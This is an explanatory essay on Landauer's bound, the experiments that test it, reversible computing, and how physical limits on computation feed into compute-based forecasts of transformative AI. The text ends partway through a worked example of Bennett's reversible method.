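# Physical lower bounds on computation and their use in forecasting the hardware needed for transformative AI

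## Where physics enters a forecast of AI hardware

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. This minimum, called Landauer's bound, is about 2.9e-21 joules per bit at room temperature (1e21 means a 1 followed by 21 zeros, and 1e-21 means one divided by that number). Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use the bound in two ways. Some use it to set an upper limit on how much computation the human brain can be doing, and so on how much a machine would need to match it. Others use it to set an upper limit on how efficient computer chips can become. Both uses are part of a wider method, in which forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive by estimating when enough computation will be affordable.

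### What a compute forecast predicts

These forecasters usually try to predict when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known forecast of this kind at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Speaking to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

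Growth rates can't be read directly from hardware, so Cotra instead forecast the year in which someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would be transformative once copied and widely deployed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, splits this forecast into two questions: how much computation the training requires, and when that much becomes affordable. To answer the second, the forecaster multiplies the number of operations by the cost of each one and finds the first year in which the total falls below what some company or government would spend. Because prices fall and budgets grow, even a very large requirement can become affordable.

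The idea is older than Cotra's report. In the 1990s and 2000s, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the brain and asked when a computer that powerful would be cheap. Cotra told Filan that such forecasts came out too early because they underestimated what it would take to find the right program. Her own forecast includes the computation needed to find that program through training.

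The result is a probability for each year. Cotra's 2020 report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a long review of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, says a timeline centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible and notes that Cotra had already moved to 2040 by 2022. The method has held up better than its dates, and physics still enters it in the same places.

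### The units

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in something like scientific notation. The speed of computation is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Multiplying 3.1 by 0.24 on paper is one FLOP, and someone who takes ten seconds for each such calculation works at 0.1 FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study whose results Cotra used, rates the V100, a graphics chip that then cost about $10,000, at about 1e14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, reaches about 4e17 FLOP/s.

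Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. City driving is one order of magnitude faster than walking, and Fugaku is about three and a half orders of magnitude faster than the V100 (own arithmetic).

FLOP/J, floating-point operations per joule, measures a chip's energy efficiency. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, puts the chips of its day at about 1e13 FLOP/J, or ten trillion operations for roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. Such a figure means little without the number format, because arithmetic on 16-bit numbers uses more energy than arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Forethought doesn't state the format for this figure, but compares it with a limit for 8-bit numbers.

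A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as which way up a coin has landed. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a thing could have, given everything an observer knows about it, and each doubling of that number adds one bit. A tossed coin under a cup has one bit of entropy because its face is unknown. Melting a gram of ice adds about 1.3e23 bits (own arithmetic, from the latent heat of ice), so the information in any computer's memory is tiny compared with the entropy of ordinary matter. It still matters because total entropy never falls, so a computer that erases a bit must add at least as much entropy to its surroundings, normally as heat. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, notes of conversations with a physicist, gives the resulting lower bound as kT ln 2 per erased bit, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's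 constant.

### A forecast in round numbers

A V100 running at full speed for three years performs about 1e22 FLOP, or about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, counting only the price of the chip (own arithmetic, as are the other costs in this example). Cotra told Filan that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for thirty years performs about 1e24 FLOP. If training a transformative model took no more than that, the chips would cost about a million dollars.

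In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) thought a larger requirement more likely. Her median estimates for training a brain-sized neural network run from about 1e31 to about 1e38 FLOP, depending on how long the model must act before it learns whether it has done well. At the V100's price, the lower figure costs $10 trillion and the higher one about a million times the world economy's yearly output. Her estimates from all methods span about 22 orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of two or three in the price of a chip is small by comparison.

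Energy adds to the cost of each operation. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on computing hardware, figures for FLOP/s per dollar commonly leave out running costs, which matter when the computation is large enough. At 1e13 FLOP/J, 1e31 FLOP takes 1e18 joules, or about 280 billion kilowatt-hours, which is roughly the electricity that the United Kingdom uses in a year. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $28 billion even if the chips were free. Efficiency also limits speed because a chip has to get rid of its heat, so lowering the energy per operation often allows more operations per second.

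A physical bound limits how much more efficient chips can become. Forethought estimates that Landauer's bound allows ordinary chips at most about 3e19 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers, about six and a half orders of magnitude above the present level. At that efficiency, the $28 billion bill would fall to about $9,000.

The other place is the requirement itself. For brain-sized networks, Cotra writes the training computation as a product:

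training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP that the model uses for each second of human-speed thinking. H is the length in seconds of one attempt at the task, after which the model gets feedback. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and K × P^α is the number of attempts needed to set them, where K and α are constants fitted to earlier training runs. Cotra bases F on the brain, starting from a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s and raising it to 1e16 on the ground that human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then divides F by about 30 to get P. Because P depends on F, a tenfold cut in F would cut the training requirement a hundredfold if α were 1 (own arithmetic). Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s was the most important parameter to get right because it features in nearly all her estimates. Anything that caps it could therefore, at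 least in principle, change the forecast a lot.

### Three questions that often run together

Take the claim "physics limits the brain to 1e21 FLOP/s, so human-level AI needs 1e21 FLOP/s". It sounds like one inference, but it mixes up three separate questions:

1. How little energy can one operation cost?
2. How much computation could the brain be doing on its energy supply?
3. How many operations does a task need at all?

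The minimum energy per operation depends on thermodynamics and the number of bits each operation erases. Calculating it requires no facts about brains or AI. This minimum applies to any machine that erases information, and it is the one that matters for future chips.

An upper bound on the brain's computation requires the same energy floor, the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, and a conversion rate between whatever neurons do and FLOPs. Carlsmith calls this the *limit method*. The conversion rate is the weak part of the estimate. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his longer study, he warns that the brain need not be performing operations that resemble the FLOPs of ordinary computers.

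How many operations a task needs depends on the algorithm, and can't be worked out from the energy floor or the 20 watts alone. By Carlsmith's figures, ResNet-152 uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a photograph, while EfficientNet-B2 uses about 1e9 for much the same task. Better software can save enough computation that Coefficient Giving, in a later model of AI progress, counts *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. On that measure, one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

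### From a floor on energy to a cap on operations

A floor is a lower limit on a quantity and a cap is an upper limit. A floor on energy turns into a cap on operations by division. Take a device that draws 20 watts, which is 20 joules every second, and suppose that no operation can cost it less than a trillionth of a joule. Then it can perform at most

20 joules per second ÷ 1e-12 joules per operation = 2e13 operations per second.

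The same floor also caps efficiency, at 1e12 operations per joule, whatever the size of the device.

The cap can be false only if the floor is too high. If the device's operations use ten times the floor energy, it performs only 2e12 per second, and the cap of 2e13 is true but loose. But if a better design could perform an operation with a tenth of the supposed floor energy, the device might reach 2e14, and the cap would be false. A low floor therefore gives a cap that is safe but usually uninformative.

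Landauer's bound is about the lowest defensible estimate of the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At body temperature, it implies that a 20-watt device can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second, the figure from which Carlsmith starts. Converting this limit into a cap on FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases, and the bound does not apply to operations that erase nothing.

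### Enough is not the same as necessary

Suppose that the exchange rate is settled and the brain does at most C FLOP/s. The argument then runs as follows. The brain performs the tasks in question. It does so with some amount of computation B, which is no more than C. So a machine with C FLOP/s has enough to perform them too, provided that it runs the right program. If N is the least that any program could manage with, then

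N ≤ B ≤ C.

C is an upper bound on N, so a high C is no reason to think that N is high. Claiming that human-level AI needs 1e21 FLOP/s confuses an upper bound with a minimum requirement.

Carlsmith explains part of this with an analogy. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge counts 100,000 bricks in an old one and concludes that 100,000 is enough. The count does not show how few bricks a better design could use. An upper bound based on the brain's energy use is even weaker than a count. It is as if the builder could not examine the old bridge and knew only that the carts that supplied it could have carried at most a million bricks. A million would then be enough, though the bridge may contain 100,000 and a good engineer might need only 20,000.

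The sizes of the gaps between the three quantities are a matter of judgment. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 1e21 at under 10%. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the study, gave a reason to think N is close to B. He expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. If it is true, a good estimate of what the brain actually does would tell a forecaster roughly how much computation is necessary. C would still be only an upper bound, because Christiano's point does not narrow the gap between B and C.

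Carlsmith also assumes that the machine has all the memory and communication speed it needs to keep its arithmetic units busy, which real machines often lack. His figure covers only running a finished system, and training takes far more computation. ResNet-152 uses 1e10 FLOP per image but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Estimating training computation from a cap on the brain's FLOP/s requires a formula like Cotra's, which has other uncertain terms.

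### Whether a cap changes anything

Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's approach as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI. Physical caps seem well suited to this modest aim. But even a correct cap changes a forecast only if it rules out something the forecaster had thought possible, so a cap above every existing estimate has no effect.

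In an early attempt to apply energy limits to a forecast, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) examined the largest of Cotra's requirements, the 1e41 FLOP she estimated for the whole of evolution. The energy available to living things capped this at 2e40 to 6e40 FLOP, a reduction of less than one order of magnitude in a forecast that spans 22. Landauer's bound gave a cap four to six orders of magnitude looser. These results leave open whether such caps change any forecast of the computation that AI requires or of the chips that will supply it.

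## Landauer's bound on erasing information

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the argument for the bound in 1961. According to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014), the practical question at the time was how little power a computer could run on. Landauer argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information.

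### Two states become one

Picture a memory as a tiny ball in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. A ball in the left valley stands for 0 and a ball in the right valley for 1. A reset is a procedure that leaves the ball in the left valley, wherever it started. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, go through the argument for such a memory. It has four steps:

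1. Before the reset, the memory holds 0 or 1 with equal probability. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, so the memory has an entropy of k ln 2.
2. After the reset, only one state is possible, and k ln 1 is zero. The memory has lost k ln 2 of entropy.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
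4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing heat, and the heat equals T times the entropy gained. So the reset releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

A reset is *logically irreversible*, because the memory holds 0 afterwards whatever it held before. Most ordinary logic gates are also irreversible. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 fits three different pairs of inputs.

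Although the ball is always in one valley or the other, an operator can't avoid the energy needed for erasure by skipping Step 1, looking at the ball, and moving it only if it is on the right. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) consider this case in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*. Looking takes no energy in principle, but it leaves the operator with a record of what the bit was. To repeat the process indefinitely, the operator has to erase these records, so the energy is spent on clearing the operator's memory instead.

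Step 4 treats temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy, as Jess Riedel, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy consulted, described it. Adding a unit of entropy to a body takes an amount of energy set by that body's temperature. A computer can store a little entropy internally for a while, for instance by warming its casing, but if it keeps running, that store fills up and the entropy has to go outside.

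### The value, and why cooling does not lower it

Boltzmann's constant is 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, so kT at 300 kelvin is 4.14e-21 joules. Multiplying by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives a bound of 2.87e-21 joules per bit erased. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the bound is about 3% higher, at 2.97e-21 joules.

Some papers give the bound as 4e-21 joules, but that is kT without the factor of ln 2, which makes it about 44% too high. The error is too small to change a forecast.

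Refrigerating a computer below room temperature doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The bound is proportional to temperature, so at 4.2 kelvin, where helium boils, it is only 4.0e-23 joules. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin. Adding that work brings the total to 2.87e-21 joules per bit, the same as for erasure at room temperature (own arithmetic). The relevant temperature is therefore the one at which the machine finally releases its heat. For a brain, Riedel said, that is the temperature of the skull and blood.

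### When the bit is partly known

The figure of kT ln 2 applies to a special case. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed its conditions: two possible states, equal probabilities and a single body to absorb the heat. The generalised bound drops the first two. It puts the minimum at kT times the fall in entropy, with the entropy expressed in units of k. Measured in bits, the rule is

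heat ≥ kT ln 2 × (H before − H after),

where H is the entropy of the memory in bits. If the memory's possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them.

A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten can usually be guessed correctly, so it holds less than one bit of information, and resetting it destroys less than one bit. The table gives the minimum energy needed to reset such biased bits at 300 kelvin (own arithmetic).

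| Chance that the bit is 0 | Entropy in bits | Minimum heat of a reset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.87e-21 J |
| 75% | 0.81 | 2.33e-21 J |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1.35e-21 J |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.23e-21 J |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Logic gates follow the same rule. Landauer worked through a small circuit with three unknown input bits, in which an AND gate combines two and the third is copied. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues repeat the calculation in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*. The eight equally likely inputs lead to only four outputs, and the entropy falls from 2.079k to 1.256k. The minimum heat is therefore 0.824 kT, or 3.4e-21 joules at room temperature. Landauer's paper gives 1.18k for the same loss. That is almost exactly the loss in bits (own arithmetic), so he may have mixed up his units.

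People often shorten the bound to "kT ln 2 per operation" because common gates lose about one bit when their inputs are random. This shorthand can greatly overstate the minimum. DeBenedictis and colleagues analysed an artificial synapse, a memory element that changes only when it receives something new. In their example, the synapse has a 1% chance at each step of receiving data it could learn from, and those data have only a 1% chance of having changed since the previous time. The minimum is about 0.0006 kT per step, less than a thousandth of the shorthand figure.

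Landauer's bound also applies to erasures that sometimes fail. If a reset leaves the memory in the right state only 95% of the time, some entropy remains, and the minimum heat released drops from 0.69 kT to 0.49 kT (own arithmetic, using a formula from Bérut and colleagues). If the average heat measured in an experiment is below kT ln 2, the erasure may have been incomplete.

### Erasing in a hurry

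Landauer's minimum applies to an infinitely slow process. A faster process releases more heat because of friction. If the ball moves a fixed distance d through a liquid in time τ, the friction force is proportional to its speed, d/τ. The heat from friction is the force times the distance, so it is proportional to d²/τ, and halving the time doubles it.

Barros and colleagues give the result for a memory with strong friction, when the erasing procedure is the best possible and the memory must end in equilibrium:

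average work = kT × (ln 2 + B/τ).

B is a constant with units of time, roughly how long the ball would take to wander from one valley to the other by itself if there were no hill. When τ is much longer than B, the extra term becomes negligible and Landauer's bound remains.

### The height of the hill is not the cost

A memory also has to keep its contents. Molecules in the surroundings constantly jostle the ball and occasionally knock it over the hill. If the hill has height E, the chance that a given kick does this is about exp(−E/kT), so a slightly higher hill holds the ball for much longer. In the experiment by Bérut and colleagues, the particle would have stayed put for about 3,000 seconds with a hill above 8 kT, but it jumped about every 10 seconds with a hill of 2.2 kT. That is a ratio of 300, and the exponential formula predicts about 330 (own arithmetic).

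A computer needs a much higher energy barrier between a bit's two states. A chip with a hundred billion bits, each with a billion chances per second to flip by accident, would have about 400 errors per second with barriers of 40 kT and about one every two weeks with barriers of 60 kT (own arithmetic).

Erasing a reliable bit doesn't have to turn the 60 kT of barrier energy into heat. A procedure can lower the barrier slowly, push the system to one side, and raise the barrier again, and the energy used to shape the energy landscape can be recovered. The unavoidable heat is still kT ln 2. Whether real devices can recover the rest, or must dissipate something like an electronvolt per reliable bit, is an engineering question.

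### The laboratory tests

Nobody could test any of this for half a century because the heat involved, about 10⁻²¹ joules, is far too small to detect directly. Jun and colleagues credit a method by Ken Sekimoto with making tests possible. If researchers know the landscape and film the particle's path, they can calculate the work the moving landscape did on the particle and the heat the particle gave to the water. The calculation excludes the energy used by the lasers, cameras and computers, which is vastly greater.

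Antoine Bérut and colleagues ran the first test of the bound in 2012. They suspended glass beads two micrometres across in water and held one with a laser beam that switched between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two energy wells about one micrometre apart. To erase the bit, they turned the laser down, which lowered the barrier between the wells from over 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the cell so the water dragged the bead towards the chosen well, and turned the laser back up. They repeated this hundreds of times at each speed, with the dragging lasting from 5 to 40 seconds.

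The average heat released fell as the erasure slowed, and the fitted curve levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.69 kT. The fit adds 8.15 kT divided by the erasure time in seconds, so a ten-second erasure released about 1.5 kT, roughly twice the bound (own arithmetic). The bound limits only the average, and some individual runs released less heat or absorbed it because random motion of the water supplied part of the work.

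A weakness of this first test was that erasure succeeded in at most about 95% of runs, because the bead could still escape while the hill was rising. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged over the successful runs to estimate the heat released by a perfect erasure. At their slowest setting, only 80% of runs succeeded, and the average heat over all runs was 0.26 kT. That is below the bound of about 0.69 kT for a perfect erasure, but above the 0.19 kT bound for an erasure with an 80% success rate.

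Jun and colleagues closed this gap two years later by using a virtual landscape instead of physical valleys. A camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied the electric force that the particle would have experienced at that spot in the landscape, updating the force every 10 milliseconds. This let them use a hill of 13 kT, high enough to stop accidental jumps and make the erasure complete. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the energy needed for erasure was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

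They also ran a control, which makes their experiment the most convincing of the early ones. They lowered and raised the same hill without the tilt, so the particle ended up in either valley at random, and there were two possible states both before and after. The work required extrapolated to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Moving the 13 kT barrier down and up therefore took almost no energy, so the energy used in erasure was needed to merge two states into one.

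More recent work has concentrated on speed. The group in Lyon replaced the bead with a cantilever, a tiny vibrating lever whose position represents the bit. Feedback electronics give it two energy valleys separated by a hill of 12.5 kT. In earlier, slow runs, it came within 1% of Landauer's bound. The lever swings about a thousand times a second and has little friction, so it erases far faster than the bead. The energy it uses beyond the bound falls to the size of the bound when erasure takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the bead (own arithmetic).

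Barros and colleagues (2026) studied erasures that take less time than the lever needs to exchange heat with the air. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train a neural network that controlled the landscape in a simulation, then ran the resulting procedures on the real lever. The simple formula for slow erasures broke down because the lever had no time to shed heat and warmed up, as air does in a bicycle pump. The energy needed for these fast erasures starts at kT instead of kT ln 2, but it grew more slowly with speed than the formula predicts. The evolved procedures failed in 0.1% to 1% of runs at speeds where the simple procedure failed completely. Barros and colleagues don't claim that their procedures are the best possible.

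For memories with strong friction, the best procedure is known from theory. *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025) reports an experiment that carried out such a procedure and reached the finite-time minimum. The extra dissipation matched the value set by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the probability has to travel as the landscape changes. The minimum for a fast erasure therefore also has experimental support, at least for a single particle in a tube of water or a similar system.

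### Results below the bound

Several experiments have reported erasures that cost less than kT ln 2. Each of them breaks one of the conditions behind the simple formula.

Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased the cantilever memory using an average of about 0.54 kT of energy, which is 78% of the bound. Their feedback electronics normally switch the lever from one valley to the other as it crosses the middle. Here they delayed the switch slightly, so the lever overshot and lost a little energy at every crossing, which cooled it below the temperature of the surrounding air. When they made the electronics switch early instead, the lever heated up and erasure took about 0.9 kT.

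Dago and Bellon don't think they broke the bound, because the electronics can delay the switch only by storing which valley the lever came from, and that information must eventually be erased. In the extreme case they describe, a very long delay would leave the lever in its original valley and the measured work would be zero, but the electronics would then hold the whole bit, and erasing it there would take the full kT ln 2.

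*Experimental nonequilibrium memory erasure beyond Landauer's bound* (2021 preprint) reports erasure below the bound by a different method. A glass nanosphere held by laser light was prepared in a state away from equilibrium before the reset began. Such a state stores usable energy that the reset can draw on. The measured work counts only the reset, and a generalised bound that includes the stored energy still holds. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes a third case, in which the two valleys differ in shape. One logical state then has more room than the other, so the fall in entropy is no longer exactly k ln 2 and the erasure can take less work.

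These results matter for a cap on computation because they show that measuring only part of a machine can give a figure for energy dissipated that is below Landauer's bound. The bound applies to the whole machine, including its controller and power supply, over a full cycle that leaves every part ready to start again.

### Quantum memories

Landauer's bound seems to apply even to a quantum bit, or qubit, made of a single atom. A test on one atom agreed with the bound, according to *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019).

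Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, tested a generalised form of the principle in a system of many particles. They cooled two parallel clouds of rubidium atoms, let atoms tunnel between them, and then stopped the tunnelling by raising a barrier over about 2 milliseconds. From images of the clouds interfering, they reconstructed the quantum state at successive moments over the next 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the memory and the rest as the surroundings, and checked whether entropy and energy moved between them as the generalised principle requires. The data fitted the theory well. The experiment supports the relation between entropy and heat, but it doesn't add another measurement of kT ln 2 because no bit was erased.

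*Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) theoretically compares erasing a qubit with erasing an ordinary bit. With unlimited time and perfect control, both have the same minimum heat. When time and control are limited, the qubit does worse. Erasing a single qubit well takes many rounds of precisely timed cooling, and any fixed number of rounds limits how reliable the erasure can be, however much heat it releases. An ordinary bit consists of many particles whose majority sets its value, like the magnetised grains on a hard disk. The operator can cool them all at once, briefly and imprecisely, and the majority will still come out right. In the setup studied, the heat grows without limit as the erasure approaches perfection. Quantum hardware therefore can't get below the bound just by being small.

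In September 2026, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published an estimate that erasing a bit stored in a superconducting vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current that can rest in one of two spots, would take about five times the energy of Landauer's bound. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the team measured the energy lost while rocking the vortex back and forth, then used simulations to estimate the energy of an erasure, which it did not measure. One of the paper's three referees opposed publication because the team had inferred the work without measuring it. The device also runs at 4.2 kelvin, and cooling it takes additional energy.

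### Whether the argument proves what it claims

Most physicists accept Landauer's principle, but philosophers of physics have disputed its proof since the late 1990s. The dispute began with Maxwell's demon, a creature James Clerk Maxwell imagined watching the molecules of a gas and opening a tiny door to let the fast ones through to one side. This would create a temperature difference without doing work, breaking the second law of thermodynamics. In the 1980s Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, argued that the demon fails because it must eventually erase its record of the molecules, which increases entropy by at least as much as the sorting reduced it.

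John Earman and John Norton argued in two papers, from 1998 and 1999, that if the demon obeys the second law, it fails by assumption, and talk about information adds nothing. If it doesn't obey the law, they argued, we need a reason to believe that erasure dissipates energy that doesn't depend on the second law. This objection applies directly to step 3 of the argument above, which assumes that total entropy can't fall.

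Bennett conceded much of this in 2003. He agreed that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but thought it useful because it explains where in a machine the heat has to be released. Riedel takes a similar view, and told Open Philanthropy that the principle follows almost trivially from the definition of temperature. The concession doesn't weaken the bound for forecasting, because everyone who applies it to chips or brains already accepts that they obey the second law.

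One of Norton's later, more fundamental objections concerns step 1. He argued that a ball sitting in one valley, even if we don't know which, is unlike a gas molecule that wanders freely through both, and that our ignorance of the ball's position doesn't count as thermodynamic entropy. James Ladyman and colleagues responded in 2007 with a proof that avoids this step. They connected an erasing device to a one-molecule heat engine and showed that if erasure released less heat than Landauer's bound requires, the pair would turn heat entirely into work. Norton replied in 2011 that the operations they allowed could be combined differently to break the second law and erase data without releasing heat.

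He also argued that no molecular-scale procedure can use almost no energy, because random thermal motion would keep undoing it. He estimated that completing a single step with odds of 20 to 1 takes about 3 kT. The laboratory tests don't settle this, because they don't count the energy used by the lasers and computers that force the steps to happen in order.

Any cap that rests on the bound would still hold if random kicks made erasure dissipate more energy. A failure at step 1 would be more serious, because some device might then erase bits for less than kT ln 2, but there is good evidence against that. DeBenedictis and colleagues cite several proofs that derive kT ln 2 per lost bit without the assumptions that critics dispute. Whenever an experiment has gone below kT ln 2, the physicists who ran it have been able to account for the missing entropy.

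### What stochastic thermodynamics adds for real computers

Landauer used equilibrium physics, but a running computer is far from equilibrium. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that Landauer's results rested on sound intuition but were informal and slightly mistaken. Since Landauer's work, physicists have developed *stochastic thermodynamics*, which tracks the probabilities of a small system's states as outside influences drive it, and assigns heat and work to each path the system might take. Sekimoto's method for the bead experiments is part of this framework.

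People often confuse logical and thermodynamic reversibility. An operation is logically reversible if its output determines its input, while a process is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no new entropy. Erasing a random bit is logically irreversible, but a slow enough erasure can be thermodynamically reversible, since it moves k ln 2 of entropy into the surroundings without creating more. Run backwards, it would turn a known 0 into a random bit and convert kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. Wolpert therefore divides the energy used by a computation into the generalised Landauer cost, which is recoverable in principle, and the energy lost through thermodynamically irreversible processes, which is not.

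Almost all the energy used by actual chips is in excess of Landauer's bound. Jun and colleagues estimated that the lowest-energy switching operations of 2014 used about 1,000 kT, and DeBenedictis and colleagues estimated that computers use 100 to 10,000 times the thermodynamic limit.

Some of this waste would remain even in a machine that ran infinitely slowly. Wolpert and Artemy Kolchinsky showed in 2017 that a procedure designed for inputs with one set of probabilities wastes energy on inputs with another. A reset tuned to bits that are 0 in 99% of cases uses 0.06 kT to erase each one, but 2.3 kT to erase a random bit, more than three times Landauer's bound (own arithmetic from their result). Real chips use the same circuits for all kinds of data, so they can't be tuned to each.

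Splitting a computation into separate gates also takes extra energy. Suppose two memory cells hold copies of the same random bit. Together they contain one bit of entropy, so a procedure that handles them jointly can erase both using kT ln 2 of energy. If each cell has its own reset circuit and the two circuits work independently, erasing the pair takes 2 kT ln 2. Wolpert and Kolchinsky have worked out such losses for whole circuits of logic gates. These results don't yet give a minimum energy for a real processor, but they show that counting kT ln 2 per bit can give an estimate that is too high or too low. Correlated or predictable data lower the minimum, and the way engineers build circuits raises the energy needed to approach it.

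### Limits on speed

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run, regardless of how much information it erases. Hans Bremermann argued in 1962 that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4e50 bits per second, which he got by dividing its total energy, mc², by Planck's constant h. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a more precise theorem in 1998. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least h/(4E) seconds to change from one state into a fully distinguishable one, so it can make at most 4E/h such changes per second, or about 6e33 per joule of E.

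In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied the Margolus–Levitin theorem to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were converted to energy for computing, the laptop would perform 5.4e50 operations per second, but it would be a fireball at hundreds of millions of degrees, with the energy of a 21-megaton bomb.

This laptop could perform Cotra's largest requirement, the 1e41 FLOP for all of evolution, in about two microseconds, even if each FLOP needed ten thousand elementary operations (own arithmetic, as are the remaining figures). More modest machines are also far from the limit. A memory element holding only kT ln 2 of energy at room temperature could still flip 17 trillion times per second, thousands of times faster than an ordinary processor's clock.

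The Margolus-Levitin speed limit depends on the energy a machine holds, while Landauer's bound concerns the energy it loses. A machine can reuse the energy it holds for the next operation, but it loses heat with each erasure. A computer that performs 1e21 operations per second and erases one bit in each must hold at least 1.7e-13 joules to meet the speed limit, roughly the energy of a single gamma ray from a radioactive atom. Under Landauer's bound, it must also release at least 2.9 joules of heat every second.

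## Reversible computing and whether it escapes the bound

Landauer's bound sets a minimum energy use only for steps that erase information, so it would not limit a computer that never erased anything. Reversible computing is an attempt to come close to this. It needs programs whose steps the machine can undo, and hardware that recovers most of the energy in its signals. If engineers could make it work well enough, the bound would no longer cap the efficiency of future chips.

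### Two kinds of reversibility

Logical reversibility (the output determines the input) and thermodynamic reversibility (the process creates no new entropy) can each occur without the other.

*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) uses a single particle in a cylinder to illustrate the slow erasure described earlier, which loses information without wasting energy. A piston slowly pushes the particle into the bottom half, which stands for 0, and letting the piston slowly back out returns all the work.

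An ordinary wire copies its input to its output, which loses no information, so its Landauer minimum is zero. Yet wires often produce most of the heat in a real computer, as David Wolpert notes in his survey *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics for Thermodynamics* (2019).

Takahiro Sagawa showed in *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (2013) that even a computation that loses information can be thermodynamically reversible if it runs slowly enough. But recovering the heat makes the erased bit random again, and the computer needs that bit blank for the next calculation. The computer can therefore avoid the heat only by not losing the information.

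### A gate that loses nothing

The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, can do the job of an AND gate without losing any information because it has as many outputs as inputs:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c ⊕ ab)

The Toffoli gate leaves bits a and b unchanged and flips bit c if a and b are both 1. Of the eight possible inputs, six come out unchanged, and 110 and 111 swap. Every output therefore comes from exactly one input, and applying the gate twice restores the original bits. If c starts as 0, it ends as a AND b, and if c starts as 1, it ends as the opposite of a AND b. Engineers can build any logic circuit from that second operation alone.

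However, each gate uses up a blank bit. Over a long calculation, the memory fills with intermediate results, called garbage, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Landauer thought most real computations would have to include many irreversible steps.

### Bennett's method

In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to clear a computation's intermediate results without irreversibly erasing them. The machine runs the program forwards, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer onto blank bits. It then runs the program backwards, which returns all the intermediate bits to 0. The copy remains because the backward run doesn't change it.

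This example (my own) applies the method to an AND of three inputs, all equal to 1, using scratch bits s and t.

| Step | Inputs | s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip s if the first two inputs are 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip t if s and the third input are 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
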